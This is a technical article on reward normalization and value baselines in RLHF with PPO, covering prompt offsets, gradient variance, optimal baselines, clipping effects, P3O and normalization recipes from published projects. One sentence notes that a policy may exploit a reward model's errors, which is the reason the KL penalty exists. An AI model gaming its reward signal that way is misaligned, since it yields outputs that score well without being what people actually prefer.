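# Global reward normalization and learned value baselines in RLHF with PPO

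## Why does a reward model have no fixed zero, and what does PPO do with its scores?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model toward outputs that people prefer when nobody can write down a formula for a good output. People compare responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict those comparisons by giving each response a score. A reinforcement learning algorithm, classically proximal policy optimization (PPO), then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes RLHF as one part of present-day post-training, along with instruction tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check.

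A reward model's scores are meaningful only as differences between responses to the same prompt. But PPO treats each score as a plain number, and the size of the scores affects how strongly it changes the language model. Most implementations therefore adjust the scores, or something computed from them, before the update.

### The pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, laid out the steps that most later work copied. The team first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations, which are responses written by hired labelers, for about 13,000 prompts. The resulting supervised model is the starting point for the later steps, and a frozen copy of it serves as the reference policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is the model that chooses the outputs.

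Labelers then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of $K$ responses yields $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each prompt gave between 6 and 36 comparisons. The comparison data covered 33,000 prompts. The reward model is the supervised model with its last layer removed. It takes a prompt and a complete response and outputs a single number as the score.

The last step needs no human labels. The policy generates a response to a prompt from another set of 31,000, the reward model scores the response, and PPO uses the score to update the policy's weights.

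The recipe predates 2022. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had already fitted a reward model to human choices among four responses and trained a language model against it. In all versions, people only compare responses to the *same* prompt.

### What the comparisons leave undetermined

Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1$ for the response the labeler preferred, $y_2$ for the other one and $r(x,y)$ for the score. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, turns a difference in scores into a probability of preference:

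$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores mean a coin toss. A gap of 2 means that the labeler should pick the higher-scoring response about 88% of the time. Training minimizes the negative log of the probability that the model gave to what the labeler actually chose:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big).$$

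Now add any number $b(x)$ to the scores of all responses to a prompt, with a different number for each prompt if one likes:

$$\big[r(x,y_1) + b(x)\big] - \big[r(x,y_2) + b(x)\big] = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2).$$

Adding the same constant $b(x)$, the prompt offset, to the reward of every response to a prompt $x$ does not change the loss. No number of comparisons can reveal this offset, because no comparison depends on it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) defines two reward functions as equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt, and notes that equivalent rewards imply the same preferences. This also holds under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings.

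*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) openly reproduced an OpenAI project that trained models to summarize Reddit posts. For one post, the largest reward model gave 2.87 to a summary from a PPO-trained model, 1.35 to a summary from a model trained by another method, −1.66 to a human-written summary and −6.72 to the rambling output of an untuned model. The gap of 1.52 between the top two scores corresponds to a prediction that labelers would choose the first summary about 82% of the time. The negative score on the human summary does not mean the summary is bad, since adding 100 to all four scores would leave every prediction unchanged.

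In the same project, Huang and colleagues trained each reward model from four random seeds, and the results suggest that the level of the scores is only loosely fixed in practice. For the 2.8-billion-parameter size, the mean score on held-out data was 0.93, with a standard deviation of 2.39 across seeds. The standard deviation of the scores was 1.36, and that figure varied by only 0.21. So changing the seed typically moved the average score by more than the scores varied within one model, but hardly changed their spread. This is about what one would expect from a loss that doesn't depend on the level. The averages pool many prompts, so they show only the drift that prompts share. They don't show how much offsets differ between prompts, which the loss doesn't limit either.

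### The objective, and where the score lands

Maximizing the learned score alone is a bad idea. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the standard reason: the policy may exploit the reward model's errors. RLHF therefore charges the policy for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The objective is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

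Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to responses and grows as their probabilities diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty per unit of KL.

The missing zero does no harm to this objective. Its best solution has a known form, which Rafailov and colleagues use as the base of their own method:

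$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}.$$

Adding $b(x)$ to every score multiplies the numerator and denominator of the optimal policy by the same factor, $e^{b(x)/\beta}$, which cancels, so the offset doesn't change the optimum. But PPO approaches the optimum gradually, using gradients estimated from a limited batch of sampled responses, and the offset can make those estimates noisy.

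A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and PPO treats each token as a separate decision, so the objective has to be spread over the tokens. For a response of $T$ tokens the usual layout is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} -\beta \log \dfrac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})} & t<T,\\[2ex] r(x,y)-\beta \log \dfrac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})} & t=T,\end{cases}$$

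where $y_{<t}$ means the tokens before position $t$. Every token pays its own KL charge, and the whole score arrives on the last one. The charges are small. With the $\beta$ of 0.05 that Huang and colleagues used, a token that the policy makes twice as likely as the reference does costs about 0.035. (A token that it makes less likely earns a small bonus.) In one of their logged summaries the final token received a score of 4.50 and every other entry was a KL charge. So nearly all the information about quality sits in one number at the end, and that number includes the offset.

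The layout applies to RLHF with a learned reward model. Lambert reports that KL penalties have become less common as training has shifted toward reasoning tasks with verifiable rewards, and that many training setups for these tasks turn them off.

### From a score to an update

PPO belongs to the policy gradient family of algorithms. Suppose a response $y$ earns a total reward $R(x,y)$. The gradient of the expected reward is a sum over all possible responses, which nobody can compute, but the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$ turns it into an average over sampled ones:

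$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* that implementations compute the token rewards once, when the policy generates the response, and hold them fixed during the update. These rewards include the KL penalties.

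The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction in weight space that makes the response more likely. The reward sets how far to move in that direction, and a negative reward reverses it. The zero matters in this basic form because a poor response with a positive score still gets a push toward higher probability, only a weaker one than a good response gets.

The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline, a quantity that does not depend on the sampled response. The most common choice is the value function. Let the state $s_t$ be the prompt plus the tokens written before position $t$, and let the return $G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$ be the reward still to come. Then

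$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}[G_t\mid s_t], \qquad Q(s_t,y_t) = \mathbb{E}[G_t\mid s_t,y_t], \qquad A(s_t,y_t) = Q(s_t,y_t) - V(s_t).$$

$V$ is the average return from this point on, $Q$ is the average return once the policy has committed to a particular next token, and the advantage $A$ is the difference between them. The policy gradient becomes

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A(s_t,y_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)\Big],$$

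with $J$ for the expected return. Tokens that turn out better than the policy's average from that point become more likely, and the rest become less likely.

Nobody knows $V$ exactly, so a network has to learn it, and the quality of the advantages then depends on how good that network is. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, worked out a way to choose how much to rely on it. They were training simulated robots to walk, but the formula carries over to text unchanged. The first ingredient is the prediction error at each step,

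$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

It compares the forecast before a token with the reward for that token plus the forecast after it. Once the response has ended, the forecast is zero. The discount $\gamma$ shrinks later rewards, and RLHF normally sets it to 1, which switches it off. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) then adds up the errors from position $t$ onward with fading weights:

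$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

At $\lambda=1$ and $\gamma=1$ the intermediate forecasts cancel and $\hat A_t$ is the actual return minus $V(s_t)$. This estimate is noisy, but it does not bias the gradient however bad the forecasts are. At $\lambda=0$ only $\delta_t$ remains, which is much less noisy but biased wherever the forecasts are wrong. Practitioners use values in between. Huang and colleagues used $\lambda=0.95$ on summaries of at most 53 tokens. The score enters only through the last error term, so it reaches the first token of a 53-token summary with a weight of $0.95^{52}$, about 0.07. Anything else the first token's advantage reflects about the score must come through the learned forecasts.

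What PPO adds is a limit on how far one batch of samples can move the policy. Sampling is expensive, so one wants several updates from each batch, but after the first update the policy is no longer the one that wrote the responses. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, track the change with the ratio $\rho_t(\theta) = \pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)/\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t\mid s_t)$ and maximize

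$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\,\hat A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big].$$

With $\epsilon=0.2$, raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage no longer improves the clipped objective once the token is 20% more likely than under the old policy. Likewise, lowering the probability of a token with a negative advantage no longer helps once the token is 20% less likely. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, the clipped objective averaged 0.82, compared with −0.39 without any clip or penalty.

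PPO's clip bounds the ratio $\rho_t$ but leaves the advantage unchanged, so it doesn't directly correct badly scaled rewards. On the first pass over a batch, $\rho_t$ equals 1, nothing is clipped, and the gradient is the advantage times $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$. A response with ten times the advantage therefore gets ten times the weight in the sum over the batch.

### Two ways in which prompts differ

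One batch mixes many prompts, and their scores can differ in level and in width.

The difference in level comes partly from the prompt offset $b(x)$. The mean score of the policy's responses to a prompt combines this arbitrary offset with the policy's real quality on that prompt, and comparison data cannot separate the two. With a verifiable reward, such as a program that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the zero is fixed by design, but mean rewards still vary because some questions are harder than others.

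The difference in width is a difference in within-prompt spread, the standard deviation of the scores of the policy's responses to one prompt. The comparison data helps determine this spread. If labelers nearly always agree on the better of two responses, the loss pushes the scores apart, and if they split almost evenly, it keeps them close. Unlike the offset, the spread is therefore not arbitrary. It also affects the optimum, since multiplying all the scores for a prompt by some factor has the same effect on the optimum as dividing $\beta$ by that factor. But the spread is an imperfect signal. Huang and colleagues found that larger gaps went with higher accuracy, but that the probabilities were not well calibrated. The spread also depends on the policy, and it shrinks if the policy settles on responses that all score alike.

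RLHF with PPO has three standard ways to handle this. The first is a bias, a constant that shifts the reward model's scores so that a fixed set of reference outputs, such as the labelers' demonstrations, averages zero. The second is reward whitening, which divides the rewards by a standard deviation computed over the batch or the run so far, and may also subtract the mean. The third is the value head, or critic, the network that learns $V$ and so can learn a different baseline for each prompt.

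A toy case with two prompts is enough to show the difference. Each prompt has two possible responses, and the policy picks each with probability 0.5.

| | Score of the better response | Score of the worse response | Mean | Within-prompt spread | Predicted preference for the better one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 11 | 9 | 10 | 1 | 88% |
| Prompt B | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 60% |

A reward model that scored A's responses 1 and −1 would fit every comparison exactly as well as this one. Giving B's responses the same scores, however, would raise the predicted agreement among labelers from 60% to 88%.

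## Why do prompt offsets cancel in the expected gradient but not in its variance?

Prompt A's mean score of 10 does not affect which response is better, and it cancels when the policy gradient is averaged over every response the policy might write. But a training run estimates that average from a few sampled responses, often one per prompt, and the gradient from a single sample still includes the full 10.

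### The cancellation

Write $s(x,y)$ for $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. Statisticians call it the score vector, which has nothing to do with the reward model's scores. For any number $b(x)$ that depends only on the prompt,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b(x)\,s(x,y)\big] = b(x)\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)} = b(x)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = b(x)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

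The probabilities of all responses sum to 1 whatever the weights are, so no update can make every response more likely at once. If every response gets the same reward, their contributions to the gradient cancel on average. Adding an offset to a prompt's rewards, or subtracting a baseline from them, therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced REINFORCE, a family of learning rules that change each weight by the product of a learning rate, the reward minus a baseline, and the derivative of the sampled output's log-probability. He proved that if all weights share one learning rate, the average update is proportional to the gradient of the expected reward. This holds for any baseline that is independent of the sampled output given the input and the weights, so in RLHF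 each prompt can have its own baseline.

The same identity holds at each token. Lambert states it for any function of the state, so a value head's prediction can change in the middle of a response without biasing the gradient. Shen and colleagues use the same argument to drop the KL penalties from tokens before position $t$. The token at position $t$ cannot change those penalties, so they act like a constant, and dropping them removes noise without changing the expected gradient. This is why the return $G_t$ counts only rewards from position $t$ onward.

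The baseline must not include the reward of the response it corrects, a condition that is easy to break by accident. The plain mean of a batch breaks it. With $N$ independent responses, each response's own reward makes up $1/N$ of the mean, which multiplies the expected gradient by $1-1/N$. The reduction is a negligible 0.2% for a batch of 512, but 25% for four responses to one prompt. Lambert describes a variant, REINFORCE Leave One Out, that avoids this bias by averaging only the *other* responses to the prompt.

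### What a wrong baseline costs

From a single sampled response, the estimate of the gradient for one prompt is $\hat g = (r-b)\,s$. This is a vector, so take its variance to be the sum of the variances of its components. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g) = \mathbb{E}\big[\|s\|^2 (r-b)^2\big] - \big\|\mathbb{E}[r\,s]\big\|^2.$$

The last term is the squared length of the expected gradient, which the baseline does not affect. The first term expands to

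$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|s\|^2 r^2\big] - 2b\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|s\|^2 r\big] + b^2\,\mathbb{E}\|s\|^2,$$

a parabola in $b$. Setting its derivative to zero gives the best baseline, and completing the square gives the price of missing it:

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\|s\|^2 r\big]}{\mathbb{E}\|s\|^2}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(b) = \mathrm{Var}(b^*) + \mathbb{E}\|s\|^2\,(b-b^*)^2.$$

If a prompt offset adds $c$ to every reward for a prompt, the variance-minimizing baseline $b^*$ also rises by $c$. A baseline that doesn't rise with it adds gradient variance proportional to the square of its distance from $b^*$.

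Williams wrote that his analysis gave "no basis for comparing various choices of reinforcement baseline". Peter Dayan solved the case of two possible outputs in 1990, and Weaver and Tao (2001) later derived the condition that $b^*$ must satisfy in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2004) proved the squared-distance formula for both constant and state-dependent baselines in *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*.

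The reward models of Huang and colleagues drift by about 2.4 from seed to seed, while the standard deviation within one model is about 1.4. If the length of the score vector is unrelated to the reward, a baseline that is off by 2.4 makes the term $\mathbb{E}[\|s\|^2(r-b)^2]$ about four times as large as a correct baseline would. The 1.4 is measured across many prompts, so the spread within a prompt is probably smaller, which would make the true ratio larger.

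Even the best baseline leaves some noise, because when the policy samples a token mid-response, the final score still depends on tokens it hasn't yet generated. Greensmith and colleagues show that the variance splits into a part that depends on the baseline and a part that comes from randomness in what follows, which no baseline can reduce.

### The two prompts again

In this example, the policy has one adjustable number per prompt, a logit $z$, and picks the better response with probability $p=\sigma(z)$. The score vector is then a single number. Williams calculated that, for this kind of unit, it equals $1-p$ when the policy picks the better response and $-p$ when it picks the worse one. At $p=0.5$, these values are 0.5 and −0.5. Multiplying the score by the reward minus the baseline gives the two possible gradient estimates for each prompt.

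| Baseline | Estimates for A | Variance for A | Estimates for B | Variance for B | Average variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 or −4.5 | 25 | 0.1 or 0.1 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Global mean, 5 | 3 or −2 | 6.25 | −2.4 or 2.6 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Each prompt's own mean | 0.5 or 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 or 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The two estimates for a prompt are equally likely, so the expected gradient is their average. This average is 0.5 for A and 0.1 for B in every row, and only the noise around it varies between rows.

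Without a baseline, A's estimates have a standard deviation of 5 around an expected value of 0.5, and it takes 100 sampled responses before the standard error is as small as the gradient itself. B has no such problem, because its scores happen to be centered on zero. Subtracting the global mean cuts A's requirement to 25 responses. But it raises B's from a single response to 625, since B now carries an offset of −5 that it did not have before, and its true gradient is only 0.1. (The zeros in the bottom row are a luxury of having just two responses. With more of them, some noise remains even at $b^*$.)

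The formula for the excess variance shows what a global constant can do in general. Suppose $\mathbb{E}\|s\|^2$ has the same value $k$ for every prompt, and let $\overline{b^*}$ be the average of the best baselines over prompts. Then the average excess variance from using one constant $c$ is

$$k\Big[(c-\overline{b^*})^2 + \mathrm{Var}_x\big(b^*(x)\big)\Big].$$

In the example, $k$ is 0.25, so this equals $0.25\,[(c-5)^2+25]$. Setting $c=5$ removes the first term. The second term comes from differences between prompts and doesn't depend on $c$, so a single constant can lower the average variance but can't remove that part. If $k$ differs between prompts, the same split holds with a weighted average that gives more weight to prompts with longer score vectors.

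The toy policy also understates one drawback of the global mean. Each prompt has its own logit, so the noise from A affects only A. A language model uses the same weights for all prompts, so a noisy update from one prompt can disturb its behavior on others.

### Is a prompt's mean reward the right target?

In the example $b^*$ equals the mean reward, because the score vector has the same length for both responses. That changes as the policy learns. Suppose it now picks A's better response with probability 0.9. The score vector is 0.1 for the better response and −0.9 for the worse one, so the rare bad response gets far more weight in $b^*$:

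$$b^* = 0.1 \times 11 + 0.9\times 9 = 9.2, \qquad \text{mean reward} = 0.9\times 11 + 0.1\times 9 = 10.8.$$

The optimal baseline weights each reward by the other output's probability, which is Dayan's result for two outputs. Here $\mathbb{E}\|s\|^2$ is 0.09. Compared with the optimal baseline, using the mean reward adds a variance of $0.09\times 1.6^2 = 0.23$, and using no baseline adds $0.09\times 9.2^2 = 7.6$. The mean therefore removes 97% of the avoidable variance.

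Greensmith and colleagues give a general expression for the extra variance from using the mean reward as the baseline instead of the optimal one. It is the squared covariance between reward and $\|s\|^2$, divided by $\mathbb{E}\|s\|^2$, so the mean is a good choice when the two are nearly uncorrelated. For an earlier conference version of the paper, they tested the choices on a three-state problem, where the mean improved on having no baseline and the optimal baseline improved on the mean. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022) also notes, for language models, that the mean reward is widely used as a baseline although it does not minimize the variance.

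Weaver and Tao prove that the average reward is the optimal constant baseline for a process that runs forever, in the limit where distant rewards count as much as near ones. Most of the return then consists of rewards unrelated to the current action, so the covariance becomes negligible. In their experiment on a three-state system, the best constant was about 0.6 times the average reward with a discount factor of 0.4, and close to the average at 0.99. The theorem does not carry over to a language model's response, which is short and ends with one score, so the weighted formula applies there.

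The distinction between the mean and $b^*$ hardly matters for prompt offsets. Both shift by the same amount as the offset, so a baseline that tracks either one removes it.

### What happens when PPO reuses a batch

So far every gradient has come from fresh samples, which in PPO is true only of the first step on each batch. The later steps weight each sample by the ratio $\rho$, which by itself preserves the cancellation:

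$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[\rho\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = 0.$$

The cancellation assumes that the samples did not influence the current weights. After the first step on a batch, the weights depend on which responses it contained, so the assumption fails for all later steps on that batch.

Clipping breaks the identity even with unlimited samples, because responses that have reached the limit drop out of the gradient. Take a positive offset $c$ so large that every advantage is positive. Its contribution to the gradient now includes only the responses that are still below the limit:

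$$c\sum_{y:\,\rho\le 1+\epsilon}\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = -c\,\nabla_\theta\sum_{y:\,\rho>1+\epsilon}\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

The right-hand side is generally not zero once some response has crossed the limit.

The toy prompts show how much damage this can do. Suppose each response is a single token, $\epsilon=0.2$, and we draw one response per prompt. The optimizer takes small steps until the clip stops it. For both prompts, the better response starts with a probability of 0.5.

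With no baseline, if the policy draws A's better response, the reward of 11 raises that response's probability to 0.6. If the policy draws the worse response, the reward of 9 raises the worse response's probability to 0.6, and the better response falls to 0.4. The two draws are equally likely, so on average the policy learns nothing from prompt A. The first small step did favor the better response, because a reward of 11 produces a larger update than a reward of 9, but both updates stop at the same limit.

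With a baseline of 10, the advantages are 1 and −1. Drawing the better response still raises its probability to 0.6. Drawing the worse one now lowers its probability to 0.4, which again leaves the better response at 0.6. The table gives the final probability of the better response in every case.

| Baseline | A, better response drawn | A, worse response drawn | B, better response drawn | B, worse response drawn |
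|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Global mean, 5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Each prompt's own mean | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Once the clip binds, only the sign of the advantage matters. Subtracting the global mean halved the average variance of the first step, but here it makes learning strictly worse. A's advantages become 6 and 4, both still positive, and B's become −4.8 and −5.2, both negative. So the policy still learns nothing on average from A, and now learns nothing on average from B either, although it could learn from B without a baseline.

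A real language model samples very few of its many possible responses. An update can therefore raise the probabilities of all the sampled responses, good and bad, by lowering the total probability of the unsampled ones.

This is the extreme case. With a small learning rate and few passes over each batch, most ratios stay inside the clipping range, and the size of the advantage still matters. PPO normally also has a value head, which should remove much of the offset before clipping is applied.

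### Does PPO treat equivalent rewards alike?

In *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) formalized the issue as a criticism of PPO. Following Rafailov and colleagues, they call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, $\delta(x)$. They call an algorithm invariant if, given the same prompts and responses, it makes *identical* updates to the policy under any two equivalent rewards. Their theorem is that PPO is not invariant, "given the same initialization of V".

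The reasoning is easiest to follow for a response of one token, where the advantage is $r(x,y)-V(x)$. Let $r' = r+\delta$. The two advantages agree only if

$$V_{r'}(x) - V_r(x) = \delta(x).$$

When two runs start from the same value head, the difference on the left-hand side is zero, so all of $\delta(x)$ goes into the advantage in the first update.

The theorem is correct but limited, because its definition of invariance requires equivalent rewards to give the same update on every sample. Plain REINFORCE without a baseline also fails this requirement, even though its expected gradient is the same under both rewards. So the theorem does not show that equivalent rewards lead PPO toward different optimal policies.

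An accurate value head meets the condition exactly, because adding $\delta(x)$ to every score also raises the true value function by $\delta(x)$. This holds for responses of any length. The predicted value rises by $\delta(x)$ at every position, so the increase cancels in each difference between neighboring predictions, and at the last token it cancels against the higher score. Every prediction error $\delta_t$ is therefore unchanged, and so is the GAE advantage for any $\lambda$.

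In practice, whether PPO is invariant to prompt offsets depends on the value head's error. Partial learning helps a lot because the excess variance depends on the square of that error. If the head has learned 9 of prompt A's offset of 10, it falls from 25 to 0.25. Wu and colleagues are right that PPO has to learn these offsets, which the preference data never contained. How quickly and how well a value head learns them is an empirical question.

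Their own algorithm, P3O, avoids the task. It draws two responses to each prompt and, before any reweighting or clipping, uses the gradient estimate

$$\tfrac12\,\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)\,\big(s(x,y_1)-s(x,y_2)\big).$$

Each response in effect serves as the baseline for the other, so the offset cancels in every pair, not only on average. For prompt A, the estimate is 1 when the two draws differ and 0 when they match, which gives the correct mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. Averaging two independent draws without a baseline would give a variance of 12.5.

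Wu and colleagues compared P3O with PPO on summarizing Reddit posts and answering questions, using policies of up to 6 billion parameters. On question answering, P3O reached higher rewards than PPO at the same KL divergence from the reference policy, and its answers won 57.0% of comparisons against PPO's when GPT-4 was the judge. These results fit the theory but are poor evidence for it, because P3O also has no value head, updates whole responses instead of tokens, and uses two responses per prompt. Any of these differences could explain the gain. A cleaner test would run the same PPO code on one reward model with and without arbitrary prompt offsets.

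### Equal variance, different outcomes

The variance formula is symmetric, so a baseline that is too low adds exactly as much variance as one that is too high by the same amount. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) shows that these two offsets can still do different amounts of harm, so variance is not all that matters.

Chung and colleagues' main example is a bandit, a problem with no prompt in which the policy repeatedly chooses among a few actions, here three with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The policy starts with about 88% of its probability on the worst action and less than 1% on the best. They trained it 15 times with each of several baselines, using natural policy gradient, which rescales the gradient to account for how strongly each weight affects the policy's probabilities.

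With a baseline 0.5 below $b^*$, the policies quickly settled on a single action, which in some runs was the one worth 0.7 rather than the best one. With a baseline 0.5 above $b^*$, every run ended at the best action, though sometimes more slowly. The variance formula gives the same value for both baselines. Some runs also got stuck with $b^*$, which minimizes the variance.

A low baseline makes nearly every advantage positive, so the policy becomes more likely to repeat whatever action it has just tried, and each repetition reinforces that action further. Chung and colleagues call this committal behavior. A high baseline makes most advantages negative, so the policy moves away from whatever it has just done, which slows learning but keeps it trying other actions. In a simpler problem with two actions worth 1 and 0 and a baseline fixed at −1, between 5% and 22% of runs ended at the worse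 action, depending on the step size. Chung and colleagues also prove that for some three-action problems, the minimum-variance baseline leads to a suboptimal policy with positive probability, while another baseline with larger variance leads to the best policy with certainty.

In these experiments, every run that used the ordinary mean reward as the baseline moved toward the best action. As a policy improves, its good actions become more common and their score vectors shorter, which tends to put the mean above $b^*$, the safer direction for an error. For prompt A at a probability of 0.9, for example, the mean is 10.8 and $b^*$ is 9.2.

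An uncorrected positive offset has the same effect as a baseline that is too low, so by this argument it should make a policy commit early to whatever it happened to sample. A negative offset should have the opposite effect. It is unclear how far this carries over to PPO on a language model. Natural policy gradient divides by the probability of the sampled action, so a rare action can cause an enormous update, whereas PPO limits updates with clipping and the KL penalty. Chung and colleagues saw both kinds of behavior with the ordinary policy gradient and in problems with several states, but the problems were small and none involved text.

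*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) finds that the variance in natural policy gradient is unbounded with or without a baseline, so lower variance cannot be why baselines help. The value baseline instead makes the updates less aggressive, and with it the method provably converges to the best policy.

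## How is the zero of a reward model set before training?

A bias, set once before PPO starts, shifts the reward model's scores so that they average zero over a chosen set of responses. Projects have differed in whose responses they used and whether they also rescaled the spread of the scores.

### From Atari to InstructGPT

Reward normalization is older than RLHF for text. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which trained game-playing and simulated robot agents from human comparisons of short clips, normalized the output of its reward predictor. A follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), reset the reward model every 100,000 steps of play to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05 over the stored clips. The team's stated reason was that a model trained only on comparisons has an arbitrary scale, although strictly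 only the zero is arbitrary under Bradley–Terry. They found 0.05 by trial and noted that deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive to the scale of rewards.

For language models, the team behind *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* normalized the reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 over responses that the pretrained model wrote to the task's prompts. Huang and colleagues traced how OpenAI's code did this. The code multiplies the raw score by a gain $g$ and adds a bias $b$:

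$$r(x,y) = g\,r_{\text{raw}}(x,y) + b, \qquad g = \frac{1}{\sigma}, \qquad b = -g\mu,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the raw scores on the sampled responses. The same steps run once before reward training and once after it:

```
function normalize(reward_model):
    gain, bias = 1, 0
    for each prompt x in a sample of the task's prompts:
        y = response from the frozen pretrained model
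        record reward_model(x, y)
    mu, sigma = mean and standard deviation of the records
    gain = 1 / sigma
    bias = -gain * mu

normalize(reward_model)
train reward_model on the human comparisons
normalize(reward_model)
```

The pass before training presumably puts the untrained model's scores on a standard scale, so that the loss starts from moderate differences between scores. The pass after training sets the zero that PPO uses. This second pass mattered more in this project than in later ones, because in some runs the team kept collecting labels while the policy trained. They retrained the reward model 19 times during such a run, each time from a new random last layer. Without the second pass, the zero could have shifted at each retraining, while the policy and its value head continued training from their existing weights. The pretrained model stays frozen, so its samples give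 every version of the reward model the same reference point.

Unlike the bias, the gain changes the predicted preferences. With a $\sigma$ of 1.36, a reward gap of 2 between two responses shrinks to 1.47, and the predicted preference for the better one falls from 88% to 81%. The gain also changes the optimal policy, as a change in $\beta$ would.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, describe only a shift. At the end of reward training they normalized the outputs so that the human-written reference summaries in their Reddit dataset had a mean score of 0. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI did the same with the labelers' demonstrations, citing the loss's invariance to shifts. In pseudocode:

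```
mu = mean of reward_model(x, y_ref) over all reference outputs
bias = -mu
```

Under the 2019 method, the starting policy's responses average zero because the policy starts as a copy of the pretrained model. When reference outputs set the zero, it is the average score of human-written text, and the policy can start above or below it. In the summarization project, zero lay somewhere between a large supervised model and a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained with human feedback. Labelers preferred the supervised model's summaries to the references 43% of the time, which would correspond to a score gap of roughly −0.3, and preferred the trained policy's summaries 61% of the time.

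### What later implementations do

Huang and colleagues followed the 2020 recipe in their reproduction, running the trained reward model over all the reference summaries and using the mean reward to set the bias in its last layer. Many other projects went back to adjusting both mean and spread. Yin, Yang and colleagues report in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) that most open-source PPO implementations z-score the reward by subtracting the mean of a calibration set and dividing by its standard deviation. They subtract the KL penalty after this step. The calibration set may be the preference data itself, in which case zero is the average reward over responses from whatever models and people supplied that data. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) describes a variant that takes both statistics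 from each new batch of policy samples, so the zero moves during training.

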